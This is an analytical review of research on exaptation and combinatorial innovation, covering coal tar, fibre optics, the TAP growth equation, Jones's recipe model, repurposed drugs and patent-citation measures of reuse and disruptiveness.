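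A useful effect can go unused for a long time, and Andriani and Kaminska describe two obstacles to its use. First, somebody has to notice the effect and accept that it is real and new. Several people saw mould stop bacteria from growing before Alexander Fleming took it seriously, and doctors who saw bacteria in ulcerous stomachs dismissed them as errors because they believed nothing could live in so much acid. Second, somebody has to connect the effect with a use, which may belong to a field the observer knows little about. For example, the doctors who watched tuberculosis patients dancing in the wards were not psychiatrists. If these obstacles are the main cause of delay, refining existing products won't shorten it much, but bringing in people from other fields might.

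### Exaptation inside a product

Coal tar compounds are fairly simple substances, but most modern products are assemblies of modules, parts that engineers can design and replace more or less separately. Andriani and Carignani (2014) called the co-option of such parts *modular exaptation*. As Andriani and Kaminska summarise the model, a module turns out, usually by chance, to do something new. Designers then deliberately choose it for that ability and adapt it to the job.

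A module can move into a different product and do a new job there. Sometimes the move opens a new niche, as when the magnetron moved from radar into the microwave oven. In other cases the inside of the product changes but its function stays the same, as when engineers took vacuum tubes from radios and gave them a new job in calculating machines.

Exaptation of this kind could be common even where trend lines are smooth. A trend may continue as long as other industries keep producing suitable parts, and falter if they stop. Forecasters would have to study the parts as well as the product to anticipate that.

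Andriani and Kaminska also distinguish a device's *functionality*, the general thing it does, from its function, the purpose people use it for. The American military used the satellite system GPS to guide bombs, and drivers now use it to find their way. The purpose is new, but GPS is still finding a position. Other uses draw on different things that GPS does. Financial traders use the atomic clocks in its satellites to time very fast trades, and scientists detect volcanic ash from the way it weakens the signal. Andriani and Kaminska think that exaptations of this second sort are likely to be more radical, though they call this only plausible.

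### Corning's glass

The American glassmaker Corning helped develop optical fibres, the thin strands of glass that carry telephone and internet signals as light. In a 2006 study, the management scholar Gino Cattani argued that part of the company's knowledge was "pre-adapted" to this work. Its researchers had built up this knowledge without anticipating fibre optics, where it later proved valuable.

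Dew (2007), in *Pre-adaptation, exaptation and technology speciation*, praised the study but wanted Cattani to call the process exaptation, repeating the biologists' complaint that "pre" suggests foresight. He also borrowed the biologist Sydney Brenner's distinction between junk, the rubbish people keep, and garbage, the rubbish they throw away. Research laboratories accumulate many findings with no current use. Some of Corning's turned out to be junk that the company could exapt and the rest was presumably garbage, but nobody could have told which was which beforehand.

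Cattani (2008), in *Reply to Dew's (2007) commentary*, tried to shift the discussion from terminology to the importance of the process in the evolution of technology. Ganzaroli and Pilotti (2010), in *Exaptation as source of creativity and innovation*, summarise his argument that "pre-adaptation" correctly described the Corning case because the company had developed its knowledge for an earlier use, the manufacture of special glass. "Exaptation" covers both features that had an earlier function and features that never had one, so researchers have to work out which they are dealing with, and the answer can depend on the date they choose.

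Cattani seems to be right about Corning's history. Dew calls the origins of fibre optics "non-adaptive", meaning that nobody designed the knowledge involved with fibre in mind. But that knowledge could still have been an adaptation for making other kinds of glass. Dew has the better case on terminology, because "exaptation" covers knowledge with or without an earlier use and doesn't suggest foresight.

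Cattani and Dew disagree less than their exchange suggests about the more important question of how much foresight Corning had. According to Ganzaroli and Pilotti, Cattani split the history into two phases to separate luck from foresight. In the first, Corning accumulated knowledge with no thought of fibre optics. In the second, it deliberately used that knowledge to get ahead in a new industry. Dew accepts the account of the first phase, and his argument doesn't require him to deny the second.

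A forecaster would want to know when one phase gave way to the other. Once Corning was aiming at optical fibre, its spending and test results would have been useful for forecasting in the usual way. Before that, a record of its progress in special glass would have shown only that it was good at special glass. An outsider who knew that telephone engineers wanted very clear glass could have done better by asking which companies knew the most about making it, and would have found few candidates.

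Ganzaroli and Pilotti conclude that if firms and governments pay only for research with an immediate market, they may leave less knowledge for anybody to exapt later. This is plausible, but Corning's success is weak evidence for it, because other companies may have kept just as much unused research and gained nothing from it.

### Can anyone state the uses in advance?

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues most strongly against prediction, claiming that nobody can list in advance all the possible uses of a machine or a part of an animal. Dew and colleagues quote a fable from his book *Investigations* (2000), in which a squirrel called Gertrude has ugly folds of skin between her front and back legs. When an owl attacks, she leaps from her tree with her legs spread and glides to safety. Her descendants inherit the folds and become flying squirrels. Before the attack, a biologist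 listing the functions of squirrel skin would have had no reason to include gliding.

If Kauffman is right, nobody can list every future use of a technology and assign each a probability. This limits forecasting and supports Dew and colleagues' claim that an entrepreneur choosing a product faces Knightian uncertainty.

A forecaster doesn't need to list every possibility. A life insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without listing every possible cause of death. Similarly, someone in 1878 could have asked whether offices would still be the phonograph's main customers in twenty years. The answer had to be yes or no, and the record of earlier inventions would have given some idea of the odds, even to a forecaster who hadn't thought of jukeboxes.

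We can know that some items don't belong on an endless list, just as seven doesn't belong on a list of even numbers. Physics likewise rules out many uses for a device, and cost rules out many more. Barve and Wagner could test the potential uses of metabolic networks, but only because they asked a narrow question. Kauffman's claim is much stronger for objects that people can use in any setting.

Some specific uses are predictable too. Andriani and Kaminska distinguish functions that are new to a device from functions that are new to the world. If people already want a job done, they can search for existing things that might do it, often by analogy. Lister's move from sewage to wounds came from roughly this kind of search, as did the use of compact discs for data. Nobody could have searched for an antidepressant this way in 1940, because the word did not exist and psychiatrists did not understand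 depression as they do now. Kauffman's argument is strongest for functions that have no name yet.

General forecasts, however, work only if new uses appear at a fairly steady rate and past cases resemble future ones. New uses also vary greatly in importance, so a forecaster could correctly predict that chemists would find twenty new uses for coal tar in a decade but not foresee that one of them would create an industry. So Kauffman's claim doesn't rule out forecasting how often new uses will appear, but it implies that their timing and effects are hard to predict.

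### Cases picked with hindsight

An obvious objection is that these examples are success stories. Historians write about Perkin's purple because it made a fortune, but not about the chemists who went bankrupt trying to sell an odd-coloured residue. Almost nobody records the by-products that never found a use. Famous exaptations can therefore show that the process happens, but we can't tell from them how often it works.

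Andriani and Kaminska tried to reduce the problem by following one material, coal tar, for a century instead of picking favourite anecdotes from the whole history of technology. This is an improvement, but they chose coal tar because they already knew of several lucky discoveries connected with it that existing theories didn't explain. They then kept only the radical innovations and largely limited the study to medicine and drugs, leaving out explosives, photography and perfume. They were open about choosing a case to develop a theory, which is reasonable, but such a case can't also measure how common exaptation is.

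Eight innovations would be too few to estimate the share of exaptations reliably, even if they were a random sample. If exactly four of them were exaptations, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 16% to 84%.

A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the results were known. For example, researchers could take all the by-products that factories in some country reported in 1850, or all the compounds that a drug company had on its shelves in 1950, and follow each for the same number of years. The list must include what Dew calls garbage, as well as failed attempts at new uses, such as a device that a firm tried to sell in a second market and then withdrew.

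Which list to use depends on the question. If a company had 1,000 shelved compounds, four of which became important drugs for unexpected uses, and it developed four other important drugs deliberately, half of its important drugs would be exaptations. But each shelved compound would have had only a 0.4% chance of becoming an important drug. The first figure is useful for explaining the company's past success, and the second for deciding whether to keep the compounds or judging whether a particular one will become important.

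Researchers would also have to define a new function before looking at the cases, and ideally have people classify them without knowing which theory was being tested. Andriani and Kaminska analysed their evidence separately before comparing conclusions, but they were building the theory at the same time. Under a strict rule, Lister's carbolic acid might count as an old function in a new place, and that change alone would lower the total from four in eight to three.

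Histories written in hindsight can also hide exaptations. The familiar story about Lister, in which a scientific theory led neatly to a medical practice, came largely from accounts that his colleagues and nephew published decades later. Inventors have reasons to describe their work as more deliberate than it was, and Lister needed Pasteur's authority to persuade his critics. A sample based on published histories could therefore count too few exaptations as easily as too many. Laboratory notebooks and hospital records from the time would be better evidence, but they can be hard to access, and correcting the date of just one discovery required special permission from an archive.

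## The view that technology advances by recombination

Raytheon had to combine the magnetron with other parts to make a microwave oven. A third view of technological change is that this kind of recombination is the main process. In the strongest version of this view, the stock of parts determines how fast technology advances, because inventors with more parts can combine them in more ways.

### Building from existing parts

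In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, the economist W. Brian Arthur accepts that variation and selection improve existing technologies, such as helicopters and mobile phones, but denies that they explain radically new ones. Engineers built the jet engine using compressors and gas turbines, which they needed precise machine tools to make, rather than through a long series of small changes to the piston engine. Each new technology can then become part of later ones.

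Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, gives the triode as an example. In the early 1900s the inventor Lee de Forest put a third electrode into a vacuum tube to detect radio signals better. He hoped the tube would also amplify them, but it didn't. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, made a working amplifier by combining the triode with other circuit components. A slightly different combination produced radio waves of a single frequency, which made modern transmitters possible. In another circuit the triode worked as a switch, and engineers wired such switches together to make the logic circuits of early computers.

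Penicillin looks like an exception, since it came from a mould. Arthur replies that turning the mould's effect into a treatment required existing methods of isolating, purifying and producing the active substance. He admits that deciding which of these methods count as penicillin's parents is partly a matter of taste. This reply makes his claim very weak, because if every tool used to make a thing counts as one of its parts, no invention could be an exception. The claim that more parts lead to faster progress could still be false, and forecasters need to know whether it is true.

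Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, simulated the process. Their computer began by wiring copies of one simple logic circuit together at random. Any circuit that performed a function on a list of useful ones became a building block for later combinations. Most combinations were useless, but after about a quarter of a million steps the computer had produced a circuit that could add eight-digit binary numbers. When the researchers removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits never appeared. The simpler circuits had been *stepping stones*, intermediate results that make later ones reachable.

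So random combination can produce complicated devices if something rewards the intermediate steps. In the experiment, the researchers' list provided those rewards, but real inventors have no guarantee that anyone will pay for intermediate steps.

### New combinations and new uses

The triode's move into computers was both a recombination and an exaptation, but either process can happen without the other. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an aeroplane, which combines a glider with an internal combustion engine. The glider still glides and the engine still supplies power, so neither part has changed its function. The tuberculosis drug iproniazid, by contrast, became an antidepressant without being combined with anything else.

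Recombination, like exaptation, is easier to forecast when people already know what they want. Someone interested in powered flight in 1900 could have listed the parts it required, noticed that gliders already existed, and tracked the power and weight of engines.

### Two centuries of American patents

Examiners at the US Patent Office label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. The roughly 161,000 codes are quite specific. One covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010.

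They counted new codes separately from new combinations of codes. Suppose one patent has code A and the next has A and B. A third patent that also has A and B adds nothing new by this measure, though it may be a useful refinement. A fourth with C, D and E adds three new codes and one new combination.

About 60% of patents introduced a new combination and the rest reused an old one, and these shares hardly changed in nearly two centuries. New codes accumulated roughly as fast as patents until about 1870, then much more slowly. Youn and colleagues put the number of codes at about 150,000 by the late nineteenth century, which leaves only about 11,000 added afterward. Because the Patent Office granted millions of patents in that later period, far fewer than one in a hundred can have introduced a new code.

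The slowdown may be partly an effect of record-keeping. When the Patent Office creates a code, examiners also apply it to any older patents that fit. This keeps the definitions consistent, but a technology that examiners first recognised in 1990 can enter the data with a date of 1880, which reduces the number of new technologies recorded for later years.

The 60% figure also includes many new combinations that are modest. About half of patents with several codes now draw them all from a single broad class of technology. Even the famous patent on recombinant DNA had 20 of its 24 codes in one class. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that found a different trend, with the share of patents based on new combinations rising from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

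On either count, recombination is common. But the patents don't support the idea that the number of available parts determines how fast technology advances. With 150,000 codes, inventors in the late nineteenth century already had about 11 billion possible pairs to choose from, so a shortage of combinations can't have limited them. Inventors have still tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

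The economist Songyuan Teng asks whether recombination sustains growth or crowds out fundamentally new ideas. The fall in new codes is compatible with either answer.

### An equation for combinatorial growth

Stuart Kauffman, whose argument about unlistable uses appeared in the previous section, has worked with several colleagues on an equation for this process. In one simple version, it is:

M(t+1) = M(t) + sum over i from 1 to M(t) of α^i × C(M(t), i)

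M(t) is the number of kinds of goods at step t, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods from M. The chance that modifying a single good yields a useful new one is α. The chance is α² for a pair of goods, α³ for three, and so on, because larger combinations are harder to make work.

Suppose there are ten goods and α is 0.01. The ten single goods contribute 0.1 new goods per step, the 45 pairs contribute 0.0045, and the 120 triples contribute about 0.0001. By the binomial theorem, the whole sum equals (1+α)^M − 1, or about 0.105 here, so a new good appears roughly every ten steps.

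The later course is easier to calculate if M grows smoothly, at a rate of (1+α)^M − 1 per step. The time needed to get from M₀ goods to M goods is then:

t = ln[(1 − (1+α)^(−M)) / (1 − (1+α)^(−M₀))] / ln(1+α)

Starting from ten goods, this gives:

| Kinds of goods | Steps from the start | New goods per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 65 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 143 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 190 | 1.7 |
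| 200 | 222 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 236 | 144 |

As M increases without limit, t approaches about 237 steps, so the smooth version reaches infinity at a definite date, which exponential growth never does. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) point out in *The TAP equation* that the number of goods stays finite if they arrive in separate steps, but it can still grow very fast. In their most extreme example, every combination works, and two goods become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10^38. No economy could follow either version to the end, so the date is only an upper limit on how long the equation can hold.

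The small number of goods is enough to explain the long quiet period at the start. With few goods there are few combinations, so almost all growth comes from modifying single goods, which adds about 1% per step. The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of goods and the number of triples with the cube, so combinations eventually contribute more than single modifications. In this example, that happens at about 127 goods, around step 203, with only 34 steps left. The first doubling takes 65 steps, and the next five take 60, 52, 37, 19 and 4.

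An exponential fitted to the first hundred steps would match them closely but forecast later growth very badly. Cortês and colleagues studied a similar case, in which single modifications are much more common than combinations, and found essentially no sign of the coming takeoff in the early curve. They conclude that nobody can predict its timing until it is under way. That conclusion is too pessimistic if the forecaster can see where new goods come from. In the example above, combinations account for about 4% of new goods at the start and 22% when there are fifty goods, so their share rises well before growth in the total looks unusual.

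Letting old goods disappear seldom makes growth steady. In one case that Cortês and colleagues simulated, growth took off after 85 steps when no goods disappeared and after 167 when 0.4% disappeared at each step. A rate just below 0.5% delayed takeoff to step 686, and above 0.5% the number of goods fell to zero.

### An explanation of the Industrial Revolution?

Koppl and colleagues use a version of the equation to explain why incomes stayed low for most of history and then rose rapidly after about 1800. Other scholars have credited English institutions, Protestant religion or even genetics for the rise. On the combinatorial account, people had always tinkered and traded, and the number of goods was bound to grow rapidly sooner or later. Bad government could delay this by making invention less rewarding, but could not prevent it.

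Their version ignores combinations of more than four goods, yet it still produces a takeoff. Pairs alone would be enough, because if M grows continuously at a rate proportional to its square, it reaches infinity in a finite time.

The model roughly matches estimates of world output from AD 1 to 2015, but this is weak evidence. Koppl and colleagues chose the parameters to fit that history and took population from historical estimates instead of explaining it. They start the world of AD 1 with 50 or 88 kinds of goods, which can't be a literal count. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), a mathematical study of the same process, mentions a simpler way to get the graph, in which innovation stayed at a low, constant rate until a change in the world economy raised it over a century or two. The combinatorial account was supposed to make that kind of special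 cause unnecessary.

The model also assumes that, for given amounts of capital and labour, output is proportional to the number of kinds of goods. Doubling the variety of goods therefore doubles output, however trivial the new ones are. There is some reason to assume this, since people usually won't make a new good unless it is worth more than what they give up to make it, but a good can meet that condition and still add very little.

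Koppl and colleagues are cautious about extending the curve into the future. They recall a 1960 article in which Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors calculated, partly as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate began to fall about a decade after that article was published.

### The capacity to test ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, also treated new ideas as combinations of old ones. He compared research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to breed better ones. He argued that possible ideas are abundant, so growth is ultimately limited by our capacity to turn them into usable ones.

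A plant-breeding station with 100 varieties has 4,950 possible pairs to cross. If it can test 50 crosses a year, testing them all would take 99 years. Acquiring another 100 varieties would raise the number of pairs to 19,900, but the station could still test only 50 a year. It might choose better crosses from the longer list, but it wouldn't produce four times as many new plants.

The combinatorial equation has no such limit. At every step, a fixed proportion of the possible combinations of each size succeeds, whether there are a hundred or a trillion, and the number of people available to try them has no effect. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a term for the limited number of inventors but leave this for later work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose 2019 model Jones describes, avoid explosive growth by assuming that extra combinations eventually stop producing extra ideas.

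### Jones's cookbook

Jones asks what happens to productivity if researchers can evaluate all the combinations. He imagines a cookbook of every recipe that can be made from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, so there are K = 2^N recipes. Each recipe's productivity is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the economy uses only the most productive one, whose productivity is Z.

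After K recipes have been tried, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is about 1/K. Likewise, if the climate isn't changing, the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K. Growth depends on how much better a record-breaking recipe tends to be, which depends on how rare very good recipes are.

In the simplest case, the share of recipes with productivity above x is e^(−θx), where a larger θ means that good recipes are rarer. Setting this share equal to 1/K for the best recipe gives:

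K × e^(−θZ) ≈ 1, so Z ≈ N × ln 2 / θ

The share of recipes that reach a given productivity falls by the same factor with each fixed increase in productivity. If we choose units so that each one-unit increase halves that share, ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and a best productivity of about 10. Twenty ingredients give more than a million recipes, about a thousand times as many, but the best productivity only doubles, to about 20.

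So productivity rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, N, even though the number of recipes grows much faster. If researchers evaluate enough new ingredients to make N grow by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year. In Jones's full model, N grows steadily because a growing population supplies more researchers.

The result depends on how productivity is distributed across recipes. It also holds for a bell curve, though with a different growth rate. If excellent recipes are more common, as in a Pareto distribution, where each doubling of productivity makes recipes rarer by the same factor, growth keeps accelerating. If they are much rarer than in the simple case, productivity may rise by only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero.

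Jones tests the model against the number of valuable new ideas. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, good ideas follow a Pareto distribution and each improvement tends to be large, so a constant flow of them can sustain steady growth. In the cookbook model, improvements are small, so the flow has to keep increasing to sustain that growth. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received even more. The number of academic publications each year has also grown by 3% to 4% annually since 1970.

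This favours the cookbook, but not decisively, because changes in patent law since 1980 may have made patents easier to get or more attractive. A separate measure of breakthrough patents, based on their text, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980.

The model also implies that researchers must search a very large number of combinations, since going from 30 ingredients to 31 adds more than a billion recipes. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations immediately, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. The economist George Akerlof reportedly remarked that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. But the history of coal tar suggests that good combinations can be hard to spot, since nobody could have told from iproniazid's ingredients that it would treat depression.

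Jones also assumes that each recipe's productivity is independent of every other's, even when two recipes share nearly all their ingredients. If similar recipes usually perform alike, the cookbook offers far fewer independent chances of success than it has recipes.

### The assumption that decides the outcome

Whether growth is explosive or steady depends mainly on how the proportion of possible combinations that succeed changes as their number grows. If the proportion stays constant, more goods make more combinations possible, which produce more goods, and growth accelerates without limit. If it falls fast enough, because people can't test everything or because better ideas become harder to find, growth can be steady.

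The rarity of excellent ideas doesn't by itself guarantee steady growth. In the cookbook model, productivity is proportional to N, so if N followed the combinatorial equation, productivity would take off too. Growth in the model is steady partly because new ingredients require researchers, whose number grows only as fast as the population. The model would need a different assumption if technology could also supply researchers, as it might if AI systems did the research.

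## How often new functions come from existing technology

Several research teams have tried to measure how common exaptation is. One team counted new uses of medicines. The others had no list of uses, so they counted citations between fields and treated them as signs of reuse.

### New uses for approved drugs

In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) studied the 83 drugs with new active ingredients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1998 to 2000. They chose these drugs without regard to whether they later gained new uses, then looked for the new uses that doctors and companies had found by 2013.

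Drugs suit this kind of study because the regulator records what each one is for when it enters the market. American doctors can then prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label use, but the manufacturer can't advertise those uses. About a fifth of American prescriptions are off-label. The study took its list of uses from DrugDex, a commercial reference database, and left out any that the database classed as ineffective. The 83 drugs had 151 uses between them when they entered the market, and later gained another 430.

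To count as exaptive, a new use had to be different enough from the original one. The researchers first judged this with a standard classification of diseases, which has 17 broad classes divided into subclasses. The new use had to fall in a different class or subclass. For example, the FDA approved tolcapone for Parkinson's disease, which is classed as a nervous system disease, but doctors also use it for depression, which is classed as a mental disorder. The researchers excluded 26 cases in which a published paper had linked the drug with the "new" use before the drug entered the market.

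A classification of diseases may list a drug that relieves cancer pain under cancer, as if it treated tumours. Two coders therefore also compared each new use directly with the original, by reading about the diseases and how the drug acts on the body. They accepted 162 of the 224 uses that the classification had counted as exaptive and added 20 that it had missed. The total is 182 exaptive uses, although another table in the paper gives 179. Both figures are about 42% of the 430 new uses.

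The exaptive share of new uses depends quite heavily on the definition. It would be 38% if a use had to pass both tests, and 57% if either test were enough. The cutoff date for counting matters less. The drugs approved in 1998 gained about 20% more new uses between 2003 and 2013, but the exaptive share hardly changed.

The 42% is a share of the new uses of existing drugs, not of the drugs themselves. Ferreira and colleagues misread it when they cite the study as an estimate that about 40% of drugs "started as something else". Of the 83 drugs, 46 had no exaptive use. If we include the uses that the drugs had when they entered the market, exaptations make up about 31% of all uses.

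The study also leaves out any change of purpose that happened before approval. It therefore doesn't count Viagra, one of the best-known exaptations in medicine. Pfizer developed the drug to treat high blood pressure, but it had become a treatment for impotence by the time the FDA approved it in 1998.

### One drug with 45 new functions

The number of exaptive uses varied widely between drugs. The average was 2.2, but one drug had 45, a quarter of the total. This was presumably thalidomide, which Andriani and colleagues call the most extreme case in their data.

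Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and left the market in 1962 because it caused severe malformations in unborn children. Two years later, a doctor named Sheskin gave it to a patient in unbearable pain from a complication of leprosy. He only wanted to sedate the patient, but the complication itself cleared up. Doctors later found that thalidomide also worked against several conditions associated with AIDS and against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood.

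Thalidomide is in the sample because the FDA first approved it in 1998. But the researchers compared its later uses with its original use as a sedative, so by 2013 people had had 57 years to find new uses, compared with 15 years for a drug first introduced in 1998. Seventeen other drugs in the sample also had approval abroad before they reached the American market, though not necessarily as long before. Without the drug that had 45 exaptive uses, the exaptive share would fall to about 35%, or somewhat more if that drug also had non-exaptive new uses.

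Thalidomide matters even more to the study's finding about radical innovation. The researchers called a use radical if it provided a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that doctors had treated badly or not at all. About 20 of the 430 new uses were radical. All but one of these were exaptive, and seven were uses of thalidomide.

Most of the radical uses were exaptive, but there were few of them and a third came from one drug. The definitions probably also favour this result, because a new use close to the original one is for a similar disease, and similar diseases are more likely to have a decent treatment already. Only about one exaptive use in ten was radical.

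Andriani and colleagues expect to find the same general pattern in other industries, though they say this is speculation. The rate may be lower there. A doctor can try an approved drug on a different disease without changing the drug, and a molecule that circulates through the whole body has many chances to do something unexpected. Someone who wants to use a machine part for a new job often has to redesign it first. However, DrugDex doesn't record every use that doctors have found, so the measured number of new uses per drug is probably too low.

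### Citations from other fields

No database lists the uses of machines as DrugDex does for drugs. *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants* (Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing, 2016) used patent citations instead. It took 19,076 American patents granted in the first half of 1991 and examined the patents that cited them up to the end of 1999.

The US Patent Office sorted inventions into classes largely by function. Each patent had one main class and often additional ones, which might reflect other applications that people already had in mind. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing counted a citation as crossing a boundary if the later patent's main class differed from every class of the earlier one. Each invention's score was the share of citations to it that crossed a boundary. The average score was 0.29.

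The magnetron, for example, was an existing technology that gained a new function in microwave cooking. A 1938 magnetron patent is classed under electric lamps and discharge devices, while Spencer's patent on microwave cooking is classed under food. None of the magnetron patent's classes suggested cooking.

However, a citation doesn't prove that anybody put the earlier invention to a new use. Inventors also cite patents to describe the background to their work or explain how their invention differs. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing therefore call their score "exaptive potential", and say they would need a detailed case study of each patent to find out whether an exaptation took place.

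They also tried to work out what makes this kind of reuse more likely, and expected it to be most common for inventions whose parts depend on each other to a moderate degree. If the parts depend on each other too much, engineers can't easily separate them or add new ones. If they depend on each other very little, it is usually because designers have set strict rules for how the parts fit together, and those rules exclude some designs. The researchers measured interdependence by counting the other kinds of components that inventors had previously combined with those in the patent. Fewer past combinations meant a higher score.

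The fitted curve rises and then falls, as predicted, but it peaks at an interdependence score of about 17, and the average patent scored 0.67. For nearly all the patents, then, more interdependence went with more citations from other classes. This fits poorly with the theory that inventions are easier to reuse when they are easier to take apart. But increasing interdependence by one standard deviation from the average raised the expected share of outside citations by only about 1.5 percentage points.

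Patents had more outside citations when the first inventor to cite them already held many patents in the relevant classes. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing take those earlier patents as a sign of skill at drawing analogies. But they count the inventor's earlier patents in two classes if that first citation crosses a class boundary and in only one class otherwise, so part of the relationship may come from this difference in counting.

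They also expected broad patents to discourage reuse by other firms, because a broad patent gives its owner more to defend. But patents with more claims received a larger share of outside citations. To explain this, they suggest that broad patents may push rivals to look for applications beyond the claims, or may protect better inventions.

### A graphite paper that became a graphene paper

Ferreira and colleagues applied a similar idea to more than 450,000 articles in the journals of the American Physical Society. An algorithm sorted the articles into fields according to which ones cited each other. For each of the most cited papers, the researchers then measured how widely its citations were spread across fields, using a normalised entropy:

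S = −(sum of p × log p) / log N

Here p is the share of the paper's citations that come from a particular field, and N is the number of fields that cite it. S is 0 if all the citations come from one field and 1 if they are divided equally among several. A second measure, the effective number of fields, is 1 divided by the sum of p². Suppose nine articles cite a paper, three from one field, two from another and four from a third. S is about 0.97, and the effective number of fields is 81/29, or about 2.8.

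The main example is a 1947 paper by P. R. Wallace on how electrons behave in graphite. Graphite consists of layers of carbon atoms, and the layers are much further apart than neighbouring atoms within a layer. Wallace therefore began by working out how electrons would behave in a single layer, as an approximation to the solid. He did not consider that such a layer could exist by itself. Physicists now call a single layer graphene, and articles in that field have cited Wallace's paper 613 times, compared with 33 citations from its original field, electronic structure.

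Putting those two totals into the formula gives an effective number of fields of only about 1.1. On this measure, a paper that a new field has taken over completely looks much like one that never left its original field. The researchers avoided this problem by following each paper year by year. Citations to Wallace's paper spread across fields as graphene researchers discovered it, then became concentrated again when graphene researchers outnumbered all the others citing it.

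Ferreira and colleagues searched mainly among the 200 most cited papers and found ten more with a similar history. These ten can't provide a rate for physics as a whole, because the researchers began with successful papers and recognised the pattern by the shape of a graph. The journals also omit much of the reuse outside physics. The researchers expected a 1950 paper on "spin echoes" to become important in nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that chemists and doctors use widely. That field didn't appear in their data, probably because people in it publish elsewhere.

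### Similar text in a distant field

He, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Innovation beyond intention*, worked in the opposite direction, from each patent back to the earlier ones that it cites. They reasoned that an exaptation carries a technology into a new field without changing it much, so they scored each pair of patents with a simple product:

exaptation value = content similarity × field distance

The study measured content similarity by using a language model to convert each patent's abstract into a list of 384 numbers, then comparing the lists. Field distance is one minus the overlap between the patents' classification codes. The study calculated these scores for 3,420,673 American patents granted between 1980 and 2010.

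One example is the Axel patent, granted in 1983, which Columbia University licensed to more than thirty organisations. It describes a way to insert foreign genes into the cells of complex organisms so that the cells produce useful proteins. Its abstract had a similarity of 0.37 to the abstract of an earlier patent it cited, and the field distance was 0.88. The exaptation value is therefore 0.37 × 0.88, or about 0.33.

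The formula gives odd results in other cases. A Monsanto patent on a soybean variety has a value of 0.43 with one of the patents it cites, because their abstracts are nearly identical (similarity above 0.92) and their fields are moderately distant (0.46). By this measure, the soybean is more of an exaptation than the Axel patent, a ranking few people would accept.

Most patents cite several earlier ones, so He and colleagues recorded the highest, lowest and average value for each patent. The highest value indicates whether the inventors borrowed anything from a distant field. But they called a patent "exaptation-driven" only if its lowest value was above a certain threshold, which excludes the soybean patent because its lowest value is zero.

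Between 1980 and 2010, the average highest value rose by 28% in computers and communications and by 39% in mechanical inventions, with other fields in between. The share of exaptation-driven patents fell over the same period. He and colleagues conclude that inventors borrow from other fields more often than they used to, but less often base an invention mainly on what they have borrowed.

Longer citation lists could produce both trends. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If a patent cites one earlier patent, its maximum and minimum are the same value, which averages 0.25. If it cites nine, the expected maximum is 0.45 and the expected minimum is 0.05, even though inventors' habits haven't changed. In the data, patents with more citations tended to have higher maximums and lower minimums, and American patents generally came to cite more earlier work over these decades.

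Missing abstracts may exaggerate the change. The Axel patent cited two earlier patents, but the researchers ignored one from 1974 because they had no abstract for it. Patents from the early 1980s cite older work than later patents do, so they probably lose more citations this way.

### Does exaptation make patents more disruptive?

He and colleagues also compared their scores with a measure of disruptiveness that Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The idea is that a disruptive invention replaces its predecessors, so later inventors cite it without citing them. The formula is:

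D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later patents that cite the invention but none of its predecessors, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the predecessors. If six later patents cite only the invention, one cites both and three cite only the predecessors, D is (6 − 1)/10, or 0.5. D ranges from −1 to 1. The Axel patent scored 0.8 over its first five years, and the soybean patent scored −0.84.

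An increase of one standard deviation in a patent's lowest exaptation value was associated with 18.3% higher predicted disruptiveness. Because average disruptiveness was only 0.042, this was an increase of less than 0.01 on a scale that spans two units. A patent's highest exaptation value correlated negatively with disruptiveness, and the relationship became slightly positive only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how varied the cited patents were.

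Even the small increase may be partly an artefact, because a patent that cites few earlier patents tends to score high on both measures. Its lowest exaptation value tends to be higher, for the reason given above. Its D also tends to be higher, because it has fewer predecessors for later patents to cite. Suppose ten later patents cite an invention but none of its predecessors, and for each predecessor, five other patents cite only that predecessor. With one predecessor, D is 10/15, or 0.67. With ten, it is 10/60, or 0.17, even though the same number of later patents cite the invention.

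He et al. report that patents with more citations had both lower minimum exaptation values and lower disruptiveness, but their regression table lists no control for the number of citations. It does include controls for how varied the cited patents were in content and field. These should partly make up for the missing control, since a patent with only one usable citation has no variety. The Axel patent has only one usable citation, so its high scores are weak evidence that exaptation made it disruptive.

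The same objection applies when researchers use the index to track disruptiveness over time. In these data, the index fell by 79% to almost 100% from 1980 to 2010, depending on the field. Inventions may really have become less disruptive, but longer citation lists and missing early records would also lower the index. The index also doesn't measure whether an invention improved performance or made money.

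### Crossing fields and changing function

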